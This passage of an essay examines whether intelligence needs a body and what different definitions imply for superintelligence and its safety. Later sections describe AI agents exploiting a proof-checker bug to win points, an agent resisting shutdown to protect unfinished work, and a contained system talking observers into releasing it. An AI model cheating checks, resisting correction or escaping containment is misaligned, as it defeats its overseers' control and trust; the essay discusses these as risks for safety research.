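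Touch may explain part of the pattern. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls shape and size "remappable" because people can learn about them through other senses, whereas nobody can feel a colour. But touch probably doesn't explain what people know about the shape and size of a killer whale, since few people, blind or sighted, have touched one.

The blind participants' knowledge was less detailed. When sorting by texture, only the sighted group put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a pile of their own. On average, both groups ranked animals by size in almost the same order, but individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted group's ranking only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found a similar pattern in gestures and descriptions,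 with blind and sighted people sharing much of their knowledge but differing in the details, most of all for animals.

Blind people can also reason about colour if they have something to reason from, such as an object's purpose. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.59 for blind people's answers. Both groups gave more colours to objects for which colour was useful. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and colours grab a child's attention.

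Locke therefore underestimated how much a person can learn without the relevant sense. A weaker version of conceptualization survives, in which the senses affect the finer details of people's concepts. A definition of *general* intelligence seems to have no reason to depend on those details, since a person is not less intelligent for not knowing that panthers and crows are the same colour.

### Models that learn from people with bodies

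A language model that has learned only from text is a more extreme case than any human volunteer, because it has never seen, touched or moved anything. Hauptman and colleagues asked a text-only version of GPT-4 their colour questions. Its answers correlated with an individual's at 0.50 on average, whether that person was blind or sighted. Like the people, it gave more colours to objects for which colour was useful.

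The size of the difference within each pair was more revealing, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than an instruction manual. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with the blind group's but only 0.23 with the sighted group's, and the 0.23 could easily be chance. This suggests that some of what GPT-4 shares with blind people comes from language, and that sighted people also draw on memories of real objects.

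*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It compares people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, have little to do with the senses. Others measure how much people experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing or another sense, or how much they act on it with the hands, mouth or another part of the body.

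The models were most similar to people on the features least related to the senses, less similar on sensory features, and least similar on motor features. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on features related to vision.

An embodied theorist would predict this order. But the improvement from images suggests that the models had too little data about the senses, and pictures can supply some of that without a body. A model that learns from photographs is like the kitten in the basket, which saw the world without choosing where to go. The task also matters. Larger models come closer to people when asked directly to rate how a word relates to the senses, but when models produce words freely, they still use sensory information in a much less human-like way.

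All of these tests share a deeper difficulty. GPT-4 began explaining its estimate for instruction manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it hadn't seen any. It learned from sentences written by people who had, and it reproduced their way of talking along with their knowledge.

A model's success therefore shows that embodied people put much of what they know into writing, and that a system can recover it from there. It doesn't show that a mind could have formed the same concepts in a world without bodies. A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because it may do badly on motor features only because people seldom write down what every reader already knows from having hands. Text by writers who never had bodies would allow a cleaner test, but no such text exists.

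The Donders Institute's *But aren’t the Chatbots already embodied?* instead concludes from the same dependence on people that chatbots have a "proxy embodiment", with people as their sensors and limbs. A chatbot gives advice, a user acts on it, the world changes a little, and some record of the change ends up in the data that trains the next model. On this account, the loop differs from an animal's only in being slower.

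Language models do learn from what happens when users act on their advice, but a cookbook has a similar feedback loop. Readers cook from it and complain that the soup is too salty, and the author corrects the second edition. If such a loop were enough for embodiment, all useful writing would be embodied. The model that learns from the results is also usually a later one than the model that gave the advice, so it is unclear which model the users would be a body for.

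Some programs learned to play Go entirely by playing against themselves, so they avoid the doubts raised by training on human text. They had no body and no human games to copy, and they became better than any person. But Go is a small domain with fixed rules, so their success shows much less about general intelligence than a language model's would if its training text didn't raise those doubts.

### Grounding without a body

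Ma and Narayanan, who argue that survival is only a difficult goal, think the embodied tradition was right to ask for grounding and wrong to think that only a body could provide it. Their argument has six steps:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience. Ma and Narayanan check this list against five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's.
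2. Motivation requires the agent to rank some states of the world above others. Symbols by themselves come in no such order, so the ranking has to come from something the symbols refer to. Motivation therefore needs grounding.
3. Prediction doesn't need grounding. Language models learned to predict human text from its statistics, well enough to pass the Turing test.
4. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes. This needs an environment with consistent rules, but the environment can be digital.
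5. Learning from experience needs a way to tell good states from bad ones, which again requires grounding, and a method for reaching the good ones. Programs already have such methods in chess, Go and other digital settings.
6. None of the four abilities needs a body, so intelligence doesn't either. But prediction alone doesn't satisfy any of the five definitions, and the other three abilities all need grounding, so intelligence needs grounding.

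The conclusion about bodies follows if the earlier steps are true, because one bodiless agent with all four abilities would prove it. The conclusion about grounding is less secure. The first step is only that the four abilities are *enough* for intelligence, so something else might be enough too.

It is also unclear how much grounding requires in a digital environment. Harnad wanted symbols to connect through the senses to things like horses, but a digital agent's symbols can connect only to other data. If the position on a simulated Go board can ground a program's moves, then grounding requires little more than an environment that responds consistently, which Legg and Hutter's agent usually has already.

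Ma and Narayanan cite *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that chess and mathematics are fairly easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as grasping an object, take enormous resources. They concede that a body may be the only workable way to learn how objects behave, even if a system could in theory learn it from images and sound alone. They deny that this matters for intelligence in general, since an agent that never deals with physical objects doesn't need to understand them. That is reasonable for an agent that stays online, but it fits poorly with a definition that requires success in a *wide range* of environments.

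The opposite view appears in Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in August 2025. They hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. They give three reasons:

- The only examples of intelligence that everybody accepts have bodies.
- If intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world, then many animals plainly have it.
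- Evolution connects the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees with the more advanced behaviour of humans.

They allow that language models may already show *simulated* general intelligence, and think that embodiment may be the key to the *actual* kind.

None of these reasons shows that a body is necessary. Until recently, everyone who had proved a famous conjecture had a body, but that didn't show that proofs require one. The definition in the second reason mentions organisms, survival and reproduction, so using it assumes much of what the hypothesis is meant to establish. The evolutionary link explains how human intelligence came about, but intelligence may also arise in other ways.

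The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. According to Fellous and colleagues, an embodied system can be physical, biological or simulated, but it needs sensors, actuators, feedback from its surroundings and an identity that lasts over time. Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent meets most of these conditions, since it browses the internet, keeps its memories in files, makes its own tools and learns from the results. It lacks a body shape, with physical limits on how it can move. Ma and Narayanan call this agent bodiless, and Fellous and colleagues might call it partly embodied, but both groups would expect it to do better than a model that only predicts text.

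The remaining disagreement is about whether an intelligent agent needs a shape and a world with something like physics in it. Evidence from people born without arms suggests that no particular shape is necessary, but only machines can provide evidence about whether an agent needs a shape at all.

### Theorems and traffic

*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (April 2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, argues that language models "are not truly intelligent". It calls them sophisticated "calculators" for words and rejects Turing's idea that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence.

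Seven months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

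The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the November blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean. Roughly, they prove that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The determinant, a very similar quantity, is easy to compute.

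The models that found these proofs have bodies only in the sense that any physical object does. They have no limbs and don't have to keep themselves alive. Their results refute the claim that reasoning at the highest human level requires a body.

An embodied theorist could reply that the models had human help. This is partly true of the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge guided the approach. But Alpöge also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorist could add that the models learned mathematics from people, whose bodies may have shaped it. That may be so, but the theorist would then be claiming only that bodies were necessary somewhere in the history of what a reasoner knows, not that the reasoner needs a body.

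Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a reasoner without a body. A prover and a proof checker interact only by exchanging symbols. The prover can take as long as it needs over each line, and if a line is wrong, it only has to write another. AIXI's framework assumes these conditions. Because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, it is also a good example of what Ma and Narayanan mean by a digital environment that can ground an agent.

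Roads lack these conveniences, and machines have had more uneven results on them. Driverless cars now do some things better than people. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the operator Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the article also reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later the cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

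Those cars have bodies by most engineers' standards, with sensors, wheels and a real risk of damage. Their mistake on the freeway looks like a failure to understand the scene, not clumsy driving. A person who sees police cars blocking a road understands at once that they are there to stop the traffic, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by seeing what is relevant. Sensors and wheels evidently don't guarantee that ability. Enactivists would say the cars lack it because nothing is at stake for them, but a language model with nothing at stake might well recognise a roadblock from a description.

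General-purpose robots are further behind. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026), a book-length survey from October, treats the move from "narrow automation" to machines that can handle varied physical tasks as unfinished. It gives particular attention to transferring skills from simulation to the real world, acting in real time and staying reliable over long periods, none of which a theorem prover needs to do. The state of robots in 2026 supports Brooks's 1991 argument that moving and sensing were the hard part of intelligence and reasoning the easier part. His advice to build complete robots first and add reasoning later has held up less well, because machines that reason were developed without them.

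The proofs therefore don't refute two of the embodied theorists' claims. The first is that physical skill requires practice with a body, or at least a good simulation of one. No theorem bears on this claim. The slower progress of robots is mild evidence for it, although another possible reason is that robots have no supply of training data comparable to the text that language models learn from. The second claim depends on how intelligence is defined. Someone who defines it as an organism's ability to stay alive in a changing world can accept that the proofs are correct and still deny that the systems that found them are intelligent.

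## What each definition implies for superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better machine, which could do the same, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". A *superintelligence* is roughly this kind of system, far more capable than people, or large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Good's argument doesn't mention a body, and several critics think this omission makes superintelligence seem easier to reach, or more dangerous, than it is.

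Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three steps:

1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be an AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step carries the condition that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

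Arguments like this one usually assume that intelligence lies on a single scale. For most of his paper, Chalmers supposes that some measure gives every possible system a value. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with 12 colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. The DeepMind team would call a system superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

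People also commonly assume that they can copy an intelligence and speed it up. An AI's makers have its full code, and any sufficiently powerful computer can run it. The makers can pause the system, restore it from a backup, move it to a faster machine or start a thousand copies with the same memories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists similar advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom also named the third assumption, in 2012. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its final goal. He added, as Stephen Omohundro had in 2008, that machines with very different goals would seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and protection from being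 switched off.

Bennett thinks Legg and Hutter's definition implicitly endorses the orthogonality thesis, because it separates intelligence from goals. This is only loosely right, because their measure takes its goals from the environment. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would score badly in environments that reward something else, unless it pursued those rewards anyway. The definition does suggest that the same skill could serve whichever goal somebody supplied.

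### Whether the argument needs a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that all intelligent beings fall on one line from less to more intelligent. An AI might excel on an IQ test and fail at something obvious, and neither result would reveal much about its general ability. The essay also points out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on the idea of a single line.

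Legg and Hutter's scale is poorly suited to describing an intelligence explosion because scores can't exceed 1. A machine that scored 0.5 could at most double its score. Chalmers points out that whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale used. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, their intelligence seems to be exploding, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which rise steadily. To know whether the growth matters, one has to know what each machine can do.

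Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that people can build into a machine at a higher level than their own. Each improvement in that ability must bring at least a proportionate improvement in the ability to build such machines. Enough of it must also bring other abilities that people care about, such as doing science.

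The argument depends mostly on the requirement that improvement be proportionate. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times better than the starting point. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, no generation is ever more than about 21% better than the starting point. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious technical obstacle, but he considered a lack of motivation to build the machines, or active efforts to prevent them, more likely to stop the process.

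Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) answers the same objection less formally, arguing that an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". The DeepMind team also say they don't use the Legg–Hutter score literally, and they set their bar for superintelligence by comparison with groups of people. So the problem of the reference machine, though serious for the score, does little to weaken the forecast, because a machine that outperformed every research institute would matter a great deal even if nobody could say how far it was from AIXI.

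### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Its summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins "Intelligence is situational". Chollet argued that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He suggested that a new human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive for long, let alone learn physics. He also argued that people's surroundings, not their brains, currently limit their intelligence, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much. In the podcast clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet traces the dispute over an intelligence explosion to the definition of intelligence that believers in one leave implicit.

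In a passage of the essay that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, Chollet also points out that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

The historical argument is weak because past failure doesn't show that something is impossible. By 1900, billions of people had also failed to build an aeroplane. It is also wrong to compare the machine to a lone brain, because a machine designing its successor could use the same libraries, laboratories and colleagues that people use, and many of those colleagues could be copies of itself. If human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation, a machine can draw on it, as language models already do by learning from text.

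Brains also matter more than Chollet allows. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child but doesn't learn algebra. Chollet is still right that a better program doesn't automatically come with better surroundings, and this affects how quickly a machine's abilities could grow.

### How fast the physical world allows

The DeepMind team estimate growth in the effective supply of computing from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply the supply by 11.25 a year, which the team round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For each system running today, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth.

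Faster programs don't by themselves speed up chip manufacturing or laboratory work. Suppose it takes ten months to develop a better chip, with five spent thinking and five making and testing prototypes. A machine that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in a day and a half, but the project would still take just over five months, slightly less than a twofold speedup. More copies of the machine would help only if they could run the tests in parallel or replace some tests with simulations.

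The team call one version of this problem the "Embodied Bottleneck". A machine may propose a new law of physics in seconds, but somebody has to check it against the world, and faster computing doesn't speed up chemical reactions. The idea rests on a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, a member of the team, that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because an agent with experiences must first connect the symbols to physical reality. The team imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity by reasoning.

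This is close to Harnad's symbol grounding problem, used as a forecast. If Lerchner is right, machines might improve only as fast as experimental science does, which would still leave room for a great deal of improvement. Machines can have sensors and run experiments, and the team think that large groups of human-level systems might outdo people even if no single member had an original concept. Research also gets harder as a field matures, but this may slow machines less than it slows people. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas starting 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher might take hours.

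The team conclude, with low confidence, that AI progress is more likely to stall before human level or pass it fairly smoothly than to stop exactly there. They think the possibility of superintelligence within a decade or two is hard to dismiss.

### Whether a finite body makes a machine safe

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. Reaching the theory's upper bound on intelligence would require a body that can express every possible fact, which nobody can build. A very large vocabulary could also make tasks too hard to compute.

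"More limited" is true in comparison with AIXI, but safety depends on how machines compare with people. People also have finite bodies, and the theory gives no figure for how close people or machines come to the bound. A machine could be within the bound and still be dangerous. By the standard in Bennett's 2025 survey, a system is more adaptable than a person if it completes every task the person completes and some others as well. A finite vocabulary doesn't rule out such a machine.

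Bennett's passing remark that making people more intelligent probably wouldn't improve their driving offers a better argument. If most dangerous activities were like driving, a superintelligence would have little advantage in them, but some aren't. The DeepMind team lists one AI effort that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user greater control of a computer, and drafted repairs for them. An attacker could look for the same flaws. Limited ability can also be dangerous, since a machine that can't predict where a crate will fall may drop it on somebody.

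Bennett's point about hardware doesn't rule out copying either. A program needs a physical machine, but a data centre contains thousands of chips of the same design, and the program runs the same way on all of them. The worry about a million copies is therefore compatible with Bennett's view that each copy is mortal.

Copying would fail if each machine learned to use the quirks of its own chip, as in Hinton's mortal computation. The DeepMind team acknowledge that analog computing, which gives up exact digital states, could in principle save energy. Engineers might therefore one day have a commercial reason to give up easy copying, and that choice would slow the growth of capability. The warehouse machines already face a milder limit. Their owner can send the program to a thousand other warehouses in minutes, but then has to wait for each warehouse to get an arm.

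A lack of limbs gives even less protection. Chalmers considers building the first advanced systems inside simulated worlds, because a machine with a body in our world could injure people and compete with them for space and energy. But a simulation that nobody can observe is useless, and what observers see can influence them. For example, the system might tell them which diseases it could cure if someone connected it to the internet. Chalmers thinks simulated worlds might contain early systems for a while, but that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

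The DeepMind team make the same point about chatbots. A model that only answers questions is still an agent whose actions consist of text. Somebody may run that text as a program or follow it as advice, so an agent without a body can still act physically through networked machines and people who take instructions.

### A claim that general intelligence is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Bennett and deny that machines will ever match people's general intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) defends an argument from their 2022 book. They hold that a person is a *complex system*, which keeps changing with its context and never settles into a fixed range of states. Computers run mathematical models, and mathematics can capture such systems only in part. They conclude that no program can reproduce what the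 whole system does. As strict materialists, they make this argument without appealing to a soul.

The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often is left with $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of the money after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. Machine learning relies on future data resembling past data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that when a process isn't ergodic, success on past data doesn't guarantee success on future data.

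A simple program can cope with this gamble. If it stakes only a quarter of its money in each round, a win multiplies the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so a typical player gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, but in that case the difficulty comes from complexity and not from the failure of ergodicity alone. The DeepMind paper points out that AIXI's theory doesn't assume ergodicity. A general theory of learning can therefore do without the assumption, although this doesn't help an agent that has already made a fatal mistake.

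People have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past, either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a human brain can respond suitably to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But evolution and childhood do a lot to prepare a brain. If a physical system can respond well without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, intelligence doesn't require such a model, and Landgrebe and Smith need another reason to think that no machine could do the same.

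Their argument against simulating a brain is stronger. Physics may permit the simulation, but someone would have to supply the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and nobody can measure that state. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a poor one to training a network, because training doesn't require anyone to write down how a brain works.

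Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests that seem to show general ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known programming test after examining 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When a successor test that used private code was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on the old one, though the new problems were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove their thesis, since a flaw in a test doesn't show that models lack the ability it was meant to measure.

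Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with new material will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training data. The 2026 proofs of long-open conjectures count against this, because no training text contained those proofs. They could say that mathematics isn't a complex system in their sense, but they would then have to rely on their argument about open-ended surroundings and give up the broader claim about new material. Even if they were right about those surroundings, a machine could fall short of general intelligence and still be very good at breaking into computers.

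### Whether a body would give a machine better goals

*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists four fallacies in AI research, the last of which is "Intelligence is all in the brain". Mitchell argued that research on embodied cognition suggests people's reasoning is bound up with their bodies, emotions and culture, so there is little reason to expect that people could build a purely rational machine and give it any goal they liked. The paperclip story seems to require a machine that can outwit humanity but lacks the common sense to understand that people did not want so many paperclips.

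Such a machine could understand what people wanted and not care, just as confidence tricksters understand their victims very well and still cheat them. Mitchell's evidence is also about human beings, whose reasoning and emotions evolved together, and a machine may acquire its abilities differently. The argument is still a useful caution about the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. How likely they are depends on how people build and train the machine.

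Bennett argues instead that a body implies goals, and that a system's purpose is what it does. But a body only narrows the choice of goals, and those that remain can still be harmful. The warehouse arm can sort parcels or throw them at people, and people with very similar bodies have fought on opposite sides of wars. If a machine did turn a city into paperclips, describing this as the purpose of its body would not make it less harmful.

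Chalmers discusses the possibility that a superintelligence would be good. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, so a superintelligence might be moral if intelligence brings rationality with it. David Hume held that reason doesn't choose our ends, which fits the orthogonality thesis. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. Neither view depends on whether the machine has a body.

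### What changes when the agent is part of the world

The physicalist definition has clearer consequences for safety. Real machines can break and can alter themselves, and they use the same electricity, metals and land as everyone else. The theory that defines AIXI gives it no physical existence, so a proof about AIXI, whether reassuring or alarming, may not hold for a physical machine.

An agent that accounts for the risk to its own code, like the one that built a shield, is less likely to wreck itself by accident. For the same reason, it may be harder to switch off, because an agent with unfinished work could see an operator reaching for the switch as a threat to that work, much like a falling anvil. Backups could change what the agent protects. The DeepMind team mention a scenario in which a digital mind loses almost nothing by dying because a perfect copy exists. The machine might then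 sacrifice its arm to defend the server that holds the copy.

Any guarantee about a machine's current code may not hold once the machine rewrites itself, and a real machine, unlike Hibbard's ideal agent, has reason to do so. Chalmers points out that even if each generation tries to give its successor the same values, a design may have unforeseen effects, or an emergency may leave no time to get the values right.

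Chalmers also describes a simulated world that is dualist by design, in which one program runs the physics and another runs the inhabitants' minds. The inhabitants would find no brains in their bodies and would probably conclude that Descartes was right. They would also find it hard to improve their own minds, since nothing they did in their world could change the program that runs those minds. This separation of mind and body, which critics call a mistake in a theory of intelligence, could therefore be a useful safety measure if engineers managed to build it. The computer running the simulation would still be in our world, and the separation would be only as reliable as the computer's software and the people in charge of it.

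Software boundaries do fail. The DeepMind team describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace its problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Legg and Hutter's measure would count the points won by cheating as success, because in their framework the reward is the goal. The experimenters wanted proofs, but the agents could tamper with the software that checked them.

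The same doubt applies to proofs about switching machines off. The DeepMind paper says that resistance to shutdown has known solutions in theory, but that turning them into practical guarantees remains an open challenge. Even the claim about theory overstates one of its two examples, a 2015 paper on *corrigibility*, the property of cooperating with people who want to correct or shut down a machine. Nate Soares and his co-authors concluded there that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. The other example is a 2016 proof by Laurent Orseau, a member of the DeepMind team, and Stuart Armstrong that certain learning agents won't learn to avoid interruptions. In their model, an interruption is a rule that overrides the agent's actions from outside, so the proof doesn't cover a machine that can rewrite the code for that rule.

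The guarantees may still hold for real machines, but someone has to prove them again for an agent inside the world. Recent theorems about embedded agents mainly cover prediction and how such agents settle into stable behaviour with one another, which is a separate problem from whether they would let people switch them off.

The table compares four definitions. "Minimal embodied" is Bennett's view, in which any physical system has a body, and "living-body" is the enactivist view that only systems that maintain themselves can think.

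| Definition | Is there a maximum? | Can systems be ranked? | How fast could capability grow? | What follows for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dualist | Yes. AIXI has the top score for a given reference machine, but no computer can run it. | Yes, on one scale, though another reference machine can reverse the order. | The definition sets no limit, because it counts turns and not seconds. | The same skill can serve almost any goal. Proofs assume that nothing can alter the agent. |
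| Physicalist | Yes, for a given program length, utility function and universe, but nobody can calculate it. | Yes, once someone has chosen the utility function and the boundary of the agent. | As fast as the world lets the agent compute, experiment and build. | The agent can break, rewrite itself and compete for resources, and so can its safeguards fail. |
| Minimal embodied | Yes, for a given task, but finite bodies fall short of it. | Partly. One system outranks another if it completes all the same tasks and more. | Quickly on standard chips, and slowly if each machine has to learn its own hardware. | A limit on machines doesn't make them safe, because people have limits too. |
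| Living-body | Its supporters haven't proposed one. | There is no agreed scale, and machines that don't maintain themselves don't count. | For living systems, no faster than they can grow and adapt. For other machines, the definition gives no answer. | Very little. A machine can be dangerous without counting as intelligent. |
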